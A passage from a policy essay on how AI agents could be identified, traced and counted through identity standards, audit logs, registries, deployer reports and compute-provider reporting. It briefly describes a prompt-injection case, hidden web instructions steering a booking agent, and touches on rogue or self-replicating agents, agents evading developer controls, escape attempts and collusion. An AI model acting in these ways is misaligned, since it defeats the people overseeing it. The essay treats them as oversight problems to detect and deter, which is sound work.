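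No intermediary can monitor agents that people run on their own hardware, so Chan and colleagues propose incident reports from the people and agents who deal with them. A report about an anonymous agent may give an investigator little to follow up, which is one reason *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) looks for ways to trace agents that nobody registered in advance.

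## Technical standards for agent identity at NIST and the IETF

Standards bodies have since taken up some of these ideas, mostly the ones that help a company control its own agents. Much of the work is happening at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes security guidelines, and at the IETF. Both start from identity and access management, the systems organisations use to control which people and programs can access their files and services. These systems work well for deciding whether to admit an individual agent, but they were not designed to count agents.

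### Which documents are drafts

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposing to test existing identity standards on agents in a NIST laboratory and publish a guide based on the results. They also ask many questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed. NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, draws on public comments on the paper to describe common mistakes. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

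The finished documents are more general. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that software presents to a service. In May six national cybersecurity agencies issued guidance on agents, which advises organisations but does not define a protocol.

Anyone can post an Internet-Draft at the IETF, and it expires after six months. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to give agents identities using existing standards. Its authors' employers include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes records that would let an auditor follow a task from one agent to the next.

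Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a session on forming a working group for such records. The IETF declined the request in July but held an AUDIT session in November, at its 127th meeting in San Francisco. It was a "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether a subject needs a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss what a group should cover.

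| Document | Date (2026) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper by Booth and colleagues | February | Draft; comments closed on 2 April |
| Guidance of six cybersecurity agencies | May | Published advice |
| Identity draft by Kasselman and colleagues | July | Draft; an IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own version |
| Audit draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz | September | Draft by two individuals; expires on 11 March 2027 |
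| Token guidelines from NIST | September | Final |
| Blog posts from NIST | August and October | Informal advice |

Many of the standards these drafts build on are years old, but organisations have not adopted them everywhere. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST in March that people expect more detailed answers from identity systems than current systems can provide.

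### How an agent gets and proves an identity

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and wants to know which agent made the mistake. The user can find out only if each agent has an identity that the others can check.

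Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, which is a running program. The language model that the program calls must never have access to the credentials, because a malicious web page could cause the model to reveal them. The identity belongs to the program, so a deployer may be able to switch to another company's model without changing the agent's identifier. Under the 2024 proposal for instance IDs, the same switch would have changed the system identifier.

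The first step is attestation. When the program for agent A starts, a separate service on the deployer's system gathers evidence about it, such as its software, machine and settings. Special hardware can supply some of this evidence, which makes it harder to fake. The service checks the evidence against the deployer's rules and issues a credential only if the evidence satisfies them.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely used system for issuing these credentials. Agent A's identifier might be `spiffe://assistant.example/flight-booker`. The first part names the trust domain (the set of systems under one issuer), and the second names the program. The credential links the identifier to a public key, and only the program holds the matching private key. A credential may last minutes or hours, and the program has to pass the checks again to renew it.

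Requiring an agent to sign its requests with a private key is safer than relying on the API keys that many agents use now. Anyone who copies an API key can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who copies an agent's credential but not its private key can do little with it, because the thief cannot sign requests. The signature can also cover the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number, which prevents the thief from reusing an old request. Alternatively, the agent and the recipient can check each other's certificates when they open a connection. That method fails if a proxy between them ends the connection and opens a new one, as proxies in large companies often do.

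So far agent A has proved only which program it is. To book a flight for the user, it also needs the user's permission. It can get this through OAuth, the standard behind buttons such as "Allow this app to access your calendar". The user logs in and approves the request, and an authorisation server issues a token that specifies the user, the agent, the permitted action and an expiry time. An extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows finer limits, such as a maximum price of €300.

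Users can skip all of this by giving the agent their own password, which NIST describes as a common pattern. The service may then be unable to tell the agent from the user. Another problem is that people who see too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

### Finding an agent at another organisation

Agent A also has to find agent B and learn how to contact it. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, does this with agent cards. The booking agency publishes its agent card, a small file, at a standard address on its website. The card lists the agent's name, provider, skills and web address, and the login methods it accepts. The agency can sign the card so that others can detect changes.

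An A2A card gives an overseer much less information than the agent cards that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, which could include an instance's goal, its ancestor and its past incidents. An agency publishes one A2A card for its booking agent, whether one instance or 10,000 are answering requests, and writes the description itself.

The card does not prove that the website belongs to the real agency. The Agent Name Service (ANS), a proposed directory for agents, ties each agent's name to an internet domain. To register `booking.agency.example`, the agency must prove it controls `agency.example`, much as a website owner does to get a security certificate. The registry then issues a certificate for the name and records the registration in a public transparency log.

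A transparency log is a list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove them without detection. The operator computes a short code from all the entries and signs it. If the operator later alters or removes an old entry, the code no longer matches the one that others have saved. The agency can also monitor the log for names that someone else has registered under the agency's domain.

The log would give overseers a public count of registered names. However, one name can stand for any number of instances, and an agent that never needs others to find it has little reason to register. The holiday sub-agents would probably not appear in the log. Overseers could also trace an agent only as far as its domain, whose owner may have registered it through a privacy service or under a false name.

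### What the airline can verify

When agent A contacts an agency's agent B, the agency can check A's signature and see that the user gave A permission to book. But it cannot tell whether A interpreted the user's request correctly, because it receives only A's version.

The second hop is weaker. Agent A signed its message to B, but B writes and signs a new message to C, so C has no direct proof that A took part. How much C learns about A and the user depends on how B logs in.

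| Connection | What the recipient can verify | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | A's identity and the user's permission, if B trusts the token's issuer | That A passed on the user's wishes correctly |
| B to C, with the agency's own account | The agency's account | That a user and another agent stand behind the request at all |
| B to C, with a token that lists the chain | B's identity, and the issuer's statement that B acts for A and the user | That B asked for what A wanted |

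B can obtain a token that lists the chain by presenting A's token to an authorisation server, which issues a new one for use with C. The new token can name the user as the person whose permission applies, B as the current actor and A as the earlier actor. Under OAuth's 2020 standard for exchanging tokens, C is to base its decision on the current actor and treat earlier actors only as information. The airline could therefore save A's name for an investigator, but should not use it to decide whether to sell the ticket.

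The exchange also works only if the airline trusts the server that issued the new token. That trust is easy to arrange inside one company, but an assistant's deployer, a booking agency and an airline would need agreements that may not exist. Without them, B may fall back on an API key. In a mailing-list reply to the AUDIT proposal, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which some agents log in with cookies or API keys. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* describes how identity, accountability and the limits on an agent's authority can fragment once A delegates to B and B calls C. Booth and colleagues ask how to handle "on behalf of" delegation but do not ask specifically about longer chains.

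### Rebuilding the chain from logs

Kühlewind and Birkholz want every participant to write its own records and link them with shared identifiers. A trace ID stays the same for the whole task, and a parent ID points to the event that led to the current one. In a simplified version for the flight, every record would have the trace ID `trip-77`.

| Record | Written by | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
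| `int-1` (interaction) | User's app | None | The user asks for the cheapest fare, up to €300 |
| `del-1` (delegation) | A | `int-1` | A authorises B to book, up to €300 |
| `del-2` (delegation) | B | `del-1` | B authorises C to book, with no price limit |
| `act-1` (action) | C | `del-2` | C issues a business-class ticket for €900 |

An investigator would start with the ticket and follow the parent IDs backwards. The €300 limit appears in `del-1` but not in `del-2`, so the mistake happened at the agency. The investigator should also look for a record of a permission change, since the user may have approved the higher price halfway through. Kühlewind and Birkholz include such records as a separate type.

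If B did not pass on the trace ID, `act-1` would have a new trace ID and no link to the earlier records. The investigator could still compare booking references and times, but would need to know which agency to ask. An ordinary payment log would be even less useful, because it might show only that someone paid €900.

The agency might try to hide its mistake by adding a €300 limit to `del-2` afterwards. To guard against this, the agency would be required to register a hash of each record with an independent transparency log when the event happens. A hash is a short code computed from the record, and any later change to the record produces a different one. The agency could still write a false record in the first place, but the investigator could compare it with the airline's own record of the request it received.

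Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the parts collude. Refusal seems the bigger problem for tracking agents, because a single uncooperative company can break a chain. The design is also meant for investigations after the event, and the draft leaves real-time use out of scope. It could make attribution much faster once the user complains about the ticket, but it would not help anyone detect the problem sooner.

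### A valid credential and a badly behaved agent

Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions that make agent B book the most expensive seats. B still passes attestation because its program and machine are unchanged. Its signature is valid and its permission to book is genuine, so every check succeeds even though the user gets the wrong ticket.

Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity systems now being built for the web can let a website identify an agent but don't settle whether the site should give it access. Flanagan likewise argues that knowing which software made a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it.

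Credentials can still help an overseer stop an agent caught misbehaving. Kasselman and colleagues include a monitoring layer that can change an agent's permissions in response to its behaviour. If an agent's credentials last ten minutes and the issuer stops renewing them, the agent loses access within ten minutes to every service that requires them. It can still use services that accept an API key, and the program itself may keep running. Sub-agents with their own credentials also keep working, so the overseer needs the delegation records to find them.

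The same arrangement leaves out many of the agents that are hardest to watch. Booth and colleagues restrict NIST's first project to agents inside organisations, where there is more control and visibility, and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. Later work may cover public-facing and personal agents. NIST also warns that agents on employees' computers are hard to track in a central list because they often run under the employee's account. OpenClaw on a work laptop is an example. An organisation could have credentials for all its cloud agents but no record of the ones on employees' computers.

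This is a reasonable place for NIST to start, because a company can require its own agents to use SPIFFE but has no control over agents run by others.

### Could overseers join the records and count agents?

A deployer could use short-lived credentials to keep a running count of its agent instances. The service that issues them records how many it has issued and when they expire. If every instance had its own credential, the number of valid credentials would be an upper limit on the number of instances with access.

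The number of valid credentials may far exceed the number of running agents. Suppose a deployer starts 6,000 agents an hour, each of which runs for 45 seconds. On average 75 run at once (6,000 × 45 / 3,600), but if each agent's credential lasts an hour, about 6,000 are valid at any moment. To count running agents accurately, the deployer would have to cancel each credential when its agent stopped, or record the stop time separately.

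A count of identifiers may also differ from the number of running agents. Kasselman and colleagues require one identifier for each agent, but a deployer could run 10,000 copies of the same program under the single identifier `flight-booker`. Flanagan reports that two IETF working groups met in November to discuss a similar ambiguity in OAuth, over whether its identifiers refer to a piece of software or to one running instance. A population count needs this distinction, although access control can often manage without it because all copies may have the same permissions.

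To count agents across organisations, an overseer must be able to tell when two organisations have dealt with the same agent. Suppose that in one day 400 agents contact a booking agency, 300 contact an airline and 250 contact a hotel chain. If each agent uses the same identifier with all three companies, the overseer can merge the companies' lists and remove duplicates. If agents use a different identifier with each company, the overseer knows only that the total is between 400, if the agency's list includes every agent, and 950, if no agent contacted more than one company.

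Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using different identifiers in this way to protect privacy. They also suggest that an organisation could replace a task's history with an opaque code before passing the task on, and keep the key. Otherwise every company in the chain could learn who took part earlier and roughly how large the task was.

An overseer who wants to merge the companies' lists would then need help from the deployers that hold the keys. An auditor with legal authority could ask each deployer to translate the codes or to report how many instances it started. The counts would reveal less about users and be easier to add up. But they would rest only on the deployer's word, so the auditor would want to check a sample of them against the records of airlines, hotels and banks.

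Linked records could also show how agents create other agents. If an ordinary flight booking produces three delegation records and another task produces 3,000, an overseer could investigate that task even without knowing how many agents exist. This is close to one of the warning signs that Tomašev and colleagues propose. The draft leaves records with the organisations that store them and proposes an optional tool for authorised auditors to search them by agent, user, task or time. It does not provide for a body that would collect everyone's records and look for such patterns.

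Technical standards alone are unlikely to create that body. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, said that federal agencies did not yet have a unified system for establishing and controlling the identity of even their own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) described what he wanted as essentially a digital "birth certificate" for each agent, which would be used to decide what the agent could do. Cossa's office planned to begin testing identity tools in the autumn.

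The comparison with birth certificates is useful for counting because a birth certificate stays on file after the person dies, whereas a SPIFFE credential can expire within the hour and leave no trace unless the issuer keeps a record. To know how many agents they had run, the agencies would need to store each agent's identifier, owner, creator, start time and stop time, and agree on what counts as one agent. They would also need a rule requiring every agency to take part.

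## Registration and reporting duties for those who run agents

No country appears to require everyone who runs agents to register them. The European Union will soon require companies to register some AI systems, and California requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents and risks. Both laws could help an overseer find the company behind a product, but neither requires the company to report how many agents it runs.

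### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act applies strict rules to high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and border control. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must enter it in an EU database before putting it on the market. According to the European Commission's text of *Annex VIII*, the entry must include the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, the member states where it is available, and whether it is still on the market. The entry has no field for the number of copies running or the number of sub-agents they start.

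Suppose a company sells a hiring agent to 400 private employers, which together run 50,000 instances a day. The database would contain one entry for the product and none for the employers, because among deployers, *Article 71* requires data only from public authorities and those acting for them. Most of the database will be open to the public, so a rejected applicant who knew the product's name could find its provider within minutes. Otherwise, the applicant would first have to ask the employer for the name.

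The holiday agent would probably not need an entry, since booking travel is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, estimate that most agents probably fall outside the list. Providers must also register systems that fall under a listed use but they judge not to be high-risk. Amendments published in July 2026 shortened these entries, so the provider no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the member states involved.

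The Act's logging duties go further than its registration duties. High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. Six months of logs may be enough to investigate a hiring agent whose bias takes months to notice. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. They must cooperate with the authorities but do not have to routinely submit their logs.

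Most of these duties have not yet taken effect. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for rules on AI built into regulated products. EU legislators postponed the rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explaining that late technical standards and slow preparation by member states had made compliance harder than expected.

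The start date for registration is less clear. The amended law, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and require logs. The registration duty is in a different section, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But a provider needs the definition to know whether it must register, so in practice the duty probably starts in December 2027.

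The rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they start to apply, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay out of the database for years. Companies often replace the model behind an agent, and how long the agent stays out may depend on whether regulators treat that as a significant change.

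Two other duties already apply. Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This matches the least specific identifier in the 2024 proposals, which shows that an agent is acting but not which one. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, which gained the power to enforce this in August. Each notification covers a model, regardless of how many agents use it.

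### Incident and risk reports in California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

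The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out some events that would matter to anyone tracking agents. Suppose a developer finds that 500 instances of its model have been running on its servers for a week without permission, and nobody has been hurt. The law's loss-of-control category does not apply, because it requires death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report the instances only if they had deceived it to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

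Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including as agents. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer that had studied the risk of a rogue deployment would have to include its conclusions. Developers do not have to say how many agents they run, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

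The 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it doesn't reduce the time taken to discover it. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. In November 2026, California also sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

### China, Estonia and Vietnam

Since 2022, China has required some providers of recommendation algorithms and similar services to file details of them with its internet regulator. In 2023 it extended the requirement to generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A company that offers an agent to the Chinese public may have to file, but a single filing describes the company and its service and can cover any number of instances of the agent.

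Blycha and colleagues compare digital identity systems in several countries and find that none in force covers AI agents. Estonia may be the first country to have one that does. Its prime minister backed a plan for "AI ID codes" that would let an agent act for a person or company within set limits, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* gives the example of an agent allowed to prepare a document or make payments only up to a certain amount. DigiconAsia reported that enforcement, liability and the timetable were still unresolved.

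A draft law submitted to Vietnam's National Assembly in October 2026 would extend electronic identities to software and let others link each program to its owner or manager. In the United States, the proposed AI AGENT Act would have NIST identify standards for authentication between agents and online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. These plans mainly aim to establish what an agent is allowed to do and for whom. The authority that issues identities could also count the agents that have them.

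### Registration modelled on company law

Lawyers who propose going further often start from the company register. *AI Model Registries* (2024) explains that when a company registers, it names someone authorised to accept legal documents on its behalf, and that delivering those documents is how a lawsuit or public enforcement begins. Someone harmed by an unregistered agent may have nobody to send the documents to.

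Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, discusses agent identifiers similar to business registrations as one of several ways to improve visibility, along with logs and real-time monitoring. He argues more broadly that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways to govern human agents, have no simple equivalents for AI agents. He proposes instead that agents serve a wider range of interests than one user's, that regulators and developers improve visibility into what agents do, and that those responsible for unsafe agents be liable for the harm. He warns against simply copying the liability rules for human agents, under which an employer's liability depends partly on how much control it has over the agent. If courts applied the same test to AI, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less.

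Kolt would instead allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. In the holiday example, the deployer could have limited what the sub-agents spent and can probably afford a refund, so it would be more likely than the user to be held liable. This would remove one reason to avoid keeping records. Kolt also notes that a human agent can normally appoint a sub-agent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. A similar rule for AI agents would give deployers a reason to record how many sub-agents were authorised and who authorised each one.

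In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a register with three tiers. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a record of the agent's attributes and gives the deployer some legal protection. Full registration requires the deployer to post a bond, which is money set aside to pay claims, and to accept a procedure for settling disputes. Werbach hopes that insurers will use the records to price their policies and that cheaper insurance will attract more registrations, so that the register would not depend on a government mandate.

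Limited liability is the main attraction of this design but also its main risk, because victims may be unable to recover their full losses. Company law addresses this problem by letting courts hold owners personally liable in some cases, and Werbach would keep that option. The scheme would also attract mostly deployers that expect to be sued. It is unlikely to attract criminals who run scam agents under false names, since they have little use for limited liability.

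Blycha and colleagues would make registration compulsory for agents whose actions have significant consequences, and tie each agent to an identified legal person. They compare this to car registration, which ensures that someone can be held responsible for an accident, though it does not prevent accidents. The deployer would register the agent when creating it and record who authorised it and what it may do. Anyone dealing with the agent would use software that first checks the registration and refuses to proceed if there is none.

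Their design could also record how agents create other agents. In a military example, each sub-agent gets an entry under the agent that started it, and one order can withdraw permission from the whole group. The holiday deployer, with a million requests a day and five sub-agents per request, would add five million entries a day. Computers might be able to handle a register that large, but few people would read it. It is also unclear who would control the infrastructure. Nooriam, the company that developed the register's protocols, currently maintains them.

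Other proposals would make the agent's business a separate legal entity. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that existing state company registries could handle "A-corps", which people would own and AI agents would operate. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports a similar "artificial intelligence company" in Delaware, arguing that it would give victims a clearly identified entity to sue for damages.

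A-corps avoid the problem of deciding what counts as one agent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) explains that a single task may involve dozens of copies, some of which exist for only seconds. A victim could sue the A-corp without knowing which copy was at fault. Counting A-corps would therefore be a poor way to estimate the number of agents, just as counting companies is a poor way to estimate the number of employees.

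Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) suggest a more private arrangement. A third-party registry would record who is responsible for an agent, while the businesses it deals with would receive only an identifier that works like a licence plate. If the agent caused harm, a business could trace it to a person through the registry. Each business would receive a different identifier for the same agent, so businesses could not follow it by comparing records, though the registry could still count agents. This partly answers Flanagan's objection to identifiers that follow a person between services.

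### What a deployer's population report could contain

The number of instances changes too quickly to track conveniently with a register of individual agents. Periodic reports from deployers would be simpler. Deployers could report totals and keep the detailed records for auditors, just as a company files accounts without listing every sale.

Such a report might look like this for the holiday deployer, which receives a million requests a day. Each request uses six instances that run for five minutes. The peak and the number of unexplained instances are invented, and the other figures follow from the example.

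| Measure | One day's figure | What it could help an overseer do |
|---|---|---|
| Instances running at once | 21,000 on average, 60,000 at the peak | Judge how many might have to be stopped in an emergency |
| Agent-hours | 500,000 | Compare total activity with the computing the deployer bought |
| Sub-agents started | 5 million, or 5 for each agent a user starts | Notice if agents begin to create more agents |
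| Share of traffic between agents | 14% | Notice if agents begin to deal more with each other |
| Instances with no recorded user or ancestor | 40 | Look for rogue deployments and faulty records |

Agent-hours are the number of instances multiplied by the time each runs: 6,000,000 × 5 / 60 = 500,000. The share of traffic between agents is 10 out of 72, or about 14%, assuming that each request involves two messages with the user, 60 tool calls, and ten messages between the lead agent and its sub-agents. A deployer that counted data instead of messages could get a very different percentage, so a regulator would need to specify the method.

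The measures are more useful together than separately. If the deployer redesigned its product so that one agent did all six jobs in succession, the number of instances would fall from six million to one million. Agent-hours would stay at 500,000, because each instance would now run for 30 minutes. An overseer who looked only at the number of instances might conclude that activity had dropped by more than 80%.

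Now suppose an update makes each lead agent start 15 sub-agents instead of five. With the same number of requests, the deployer would start 16 million instances a day, and the average number running at once would rise to about 56,000. Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to notice such jumps in agent creation. If the jump happened on the first day of a quarter, an overseer relying on quarterly reports would not learn of it for at least three months. Rules could also require the deployer to send an alert within a day if the number of sub-agents per request doubled in a week.

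Reports would also have to avoid counting the same agent twice. When a travel company runs its agent on another company's model, both could report the same instances. The simplest rule would be for whoever starts an instance to report it, and for the model company to report only how much computing its customers use. Auditors could then compare the two. If the travel company reported 10,000 agent-hours but bought enough model use for a million, it would need to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a few very active agents can use as much computing as many slow ones.

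The report would also cover a deployer's internal agents, on a separate line. Customers may complain when a public product misbehaves, but perhaps nobody outside the company would notice a problem with agents that only its staff use.

### What companies publish and have promised

AI companies publish little that would fit in this table. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, for example, covers work periods and tool calls but does not count instances. The gap may be partly technical, because some of the information belongs to the customers who run the agents.

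Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies publish "model deployment cards" each quarter, with some figures reserved for auditors or regulators. For a company's internal agents, the cards could include token use for each model, how long agents can run on their own, escape attempts, and signs of coordination or collusion between agents. Hadfield and colleagues argue that developers already have most of this data and that one company's decision to publish could put pressure on others to follow. Their list does not include the number of instances or sub-agents, but a company that tracks coordination between agents would probably have enough data to estimate both.

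The main voluntary commitments in the United States concern oversight within companies. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require a report on agent populations, which the auditors could check, but none of the deadlines announced so far is for such a report.

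Auditors would be valuable because outsiders can't easily check a deployer's own figures. They could pick a random hour, compare the deployer's count with its computing bills and a sample of logs, and ask about any unexplained instances. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has begun a related kind of inspection by reviewing agents inside four AI companies.

### What compute providers could report

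Some agents have no deployer who would file a report. For example, a criminal might rent servers to run a downloadable model, or an agent might rent its own servers. Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers could help oversee such agents when they run on a large scale.

A provider would start by identifying its customers, much as banks do, checking who each customer is, who controls the account and where the money comes from. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large AI models. The department had not issued a final rule when the administration changed a year later. The reporting duty would have applied only to training, so a customer could have run a million agents on an existing model without triggering it.

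A rule for agents would need a threshold based on the hardware a customer rents to run models. Providers already record the number and type of chips, the hours of use and the volume of network traffic for billing and maintenance. They can also get some idea of whether a customer is training a model or running agents without reading the content of the work. Training a large model typically keeps many chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Running agents tends to involve many short exchanges with users, websites and other services.

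These signs are ambiguous because a busy chatbot can produce much the same pattern as a large group of agents. The number of chips also gives only a rough idea of how many agents they could support. If a chip can generate 2,000 tokens a second and each agent needs 50, one chip can support 40 agents and 500 chips can support 20,000. With a smaller model that runs ten times as fast, 500 chips could support 200,000. The provider could report that a customer had unusual capacity, and an overseer would have to ask what it was for.

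A more serious gap is that many agents need very little rented hardware. An OpenClaw agent's program can run on a cheap server while the model runs at OpenAI or Anthropic. The customer's server use would be well below any sensible threshold for the company renting it out. The model company would see the requests, so it would also have to identify its customers and add up each customer's use across accounts. Hadfield and colleagues suggest another possible check, requiring agents to give additional information before they rent AI chips.

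Neither approach covers models run on private hardware. Someone who runs a small model on a home computer has no provider to identify them and no rental bill to report, and neither would a self-replicating agent that took over such computers. Overseers could track bulk sales of AI chips, but treating everyone who buys a gaming computer as a potential operator of a rogue population would make little sense.

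### Thresholds in futures markets

Futures markets offer a tested example of how to set thresholds and combine accounts. Traders in these markets agree to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which Chan and colleagues cite as a model for protecting privacy, watches for traders whose positions are large enough to distort prices.

Brokers and other clearing firms report daily to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) on every account above a certain size. For corn, the threshold is 250 contracts, or 1.25 million bushels. The firm also identifies who owns and controls the account, and the CFTC can ask the trader for more details. The reports leave out small traders, but the CFTC says reported positions usually make up 70 to 90% of all open contracts. A similar rule for computing could cover most large groups of agents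 on rented hardware without requiring reports on most customers.

Traders often use several brokers, so the CFTC combines accounts that have the same owner or controller. If a trader has 300 corn contracts with each of two brokers, both brokers report, and the CFTC adds the positions to get 600. An overseer of agents could do the same with a customer that rents 300 chips from each of two cloud companies.

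The trader can avoid being reported by dividing the same 600 contracts equally among three brokers, because none has to report a position of 200. A cloud customer could do the same, so the threshold should be well below the level that worries the overseer. The rule would also need to cover accounts with different owners but the same controller. Otherwise, if agents recruited people to rent servers for them, as in Karnofsky's scenario, those people would look like unrelated small customers.

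Agents are harder to track than futures because there is no known total to compare reports against. The CFTC can work out what share of the futures market its reports cover because clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, know the total number of open contracts. Without an equivalent total for agents, a regulator could not work out what share of them a reporting scheme covered, even if the scheme were very successful.

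The other difference is that a corn contract is always 5,000 bushels, but a chip can support more agents each year as models become more efficient. If the computing cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, 500 chips that can support 20,000 agents now could support 80,000 a year later. Regulators would have to lower the threshold regularly to keep covering populations of the same size, and each reduction would also cover more ordinary customers.

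### Cost, borders and the agents that stay unregistered

The burden of these duties depends mostly on what must be registered. Registering every instance of the holiday agent would produce about 2.2 billion entries a year for a single product. A register of deployers and products, with quarterly totals, would add little work for a large AI company, since it needs similar data to bill customers and plan capacity. Small companies may find even that burdensome, so exempting deployers below a certain number of agent-hours would be reasonable.

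Customer checks are more burdensome because they affect many people who have nothing to do with rogue agents. Hadfield and colleagues consider extending such checks across the economy to keep rogue agents away from money, and conclude that this would be onerous and hard to apply uniformly. A duty to check only customers who rent large numbers of AI chips would affect far fewer companies and customers. I think we should start there, even though it would miss agents that use little hardware.

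National rules also have limited reach. *How to Count AIs* accepts that a register would eventually need international coordination because agents operate globally. Every ship on an international voyage must be registered somewhere, but owners can choose the country, and many choose one with low taxes and light rules. Without coordination, deployers could do the same. A country can still require foreign agents to show a registration it recognises before they open a bank account or rent servers there, much as ports inspect foreign ships.

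The most common objection is that only honest deployers will register. Blycha and colleagues partly accept this. They say the benefits of their scheme grow with the share of agents registered, and that this share falls as long as companies deploy agents without registering them, so they want registration to start early. They also expect unregistered agents to lose access to resources as more businesses refuse to deal with them. That would hinder an agent that has to buy computing power or sell its work, but it might not hinder one that uses stolen accounts or passes as a human customer.

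A register of honest deployers can still help investigators find the others by elimination. If a bank receives 10,000 payment requests from agents in a day and can match 9,800 to registered deployers, its investigators only need to examine the other 200. But the bank must first recognise that the requests come from agents, and it needs some other way to find out who sent the unmatched ones.

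## Counting agents from the outside: the AI Agent Index and Moltbook

Companies that make AI agents do little to help a bank identify the agents among its customers. The most systematic evidence is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a February 2026 survey of 30 agent products. It found no documented default for telling people they are dealing with an AI for 21 of the products. Developers publish the details a website needs to recognise an agent's visits for only seven.

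### How the index chose and documented its agents

The AI Agent Index covers 30 products that met its criteria on 31 December 2025, out of 95 candidates found using language models. Each agent had to do most of a task by itself, make at least three tool calls without help, change things as well as read them, and adapt to new tasks. It also needed some sign of influence, such as 10,000 online searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills. Twelve of the 30 were chat applications, five worked mainly through a browser or device, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build agents.

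Seven of the researchers then looked for 45 facts about each product, or 1,350 in all. They read public documents and tried demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers found no public information for 227 of the facts, so an agent may identify itself more often than its entry suggests.

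The index lists products, so it doesn't show how many agents are running. HubSpot's agent builder has one entry, however many agents customers build with it. The index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally and specialised agents such as GitHub Copilot, which only writes code. AIAgentsList.com, a directory with looser criteria, has more than 600 entries.

A count could start with the records of the companies that supply the models. Nearly all the products depend on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so these three companies process most of the agents' model requests. Their records would cover far more of the agents' activity than any website's traffic log. But Anthropic has had difficulty grouping tool calls into sessions, which suggests that estimating the number of instances from those requests would take some work.

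### How a website recognises an agent

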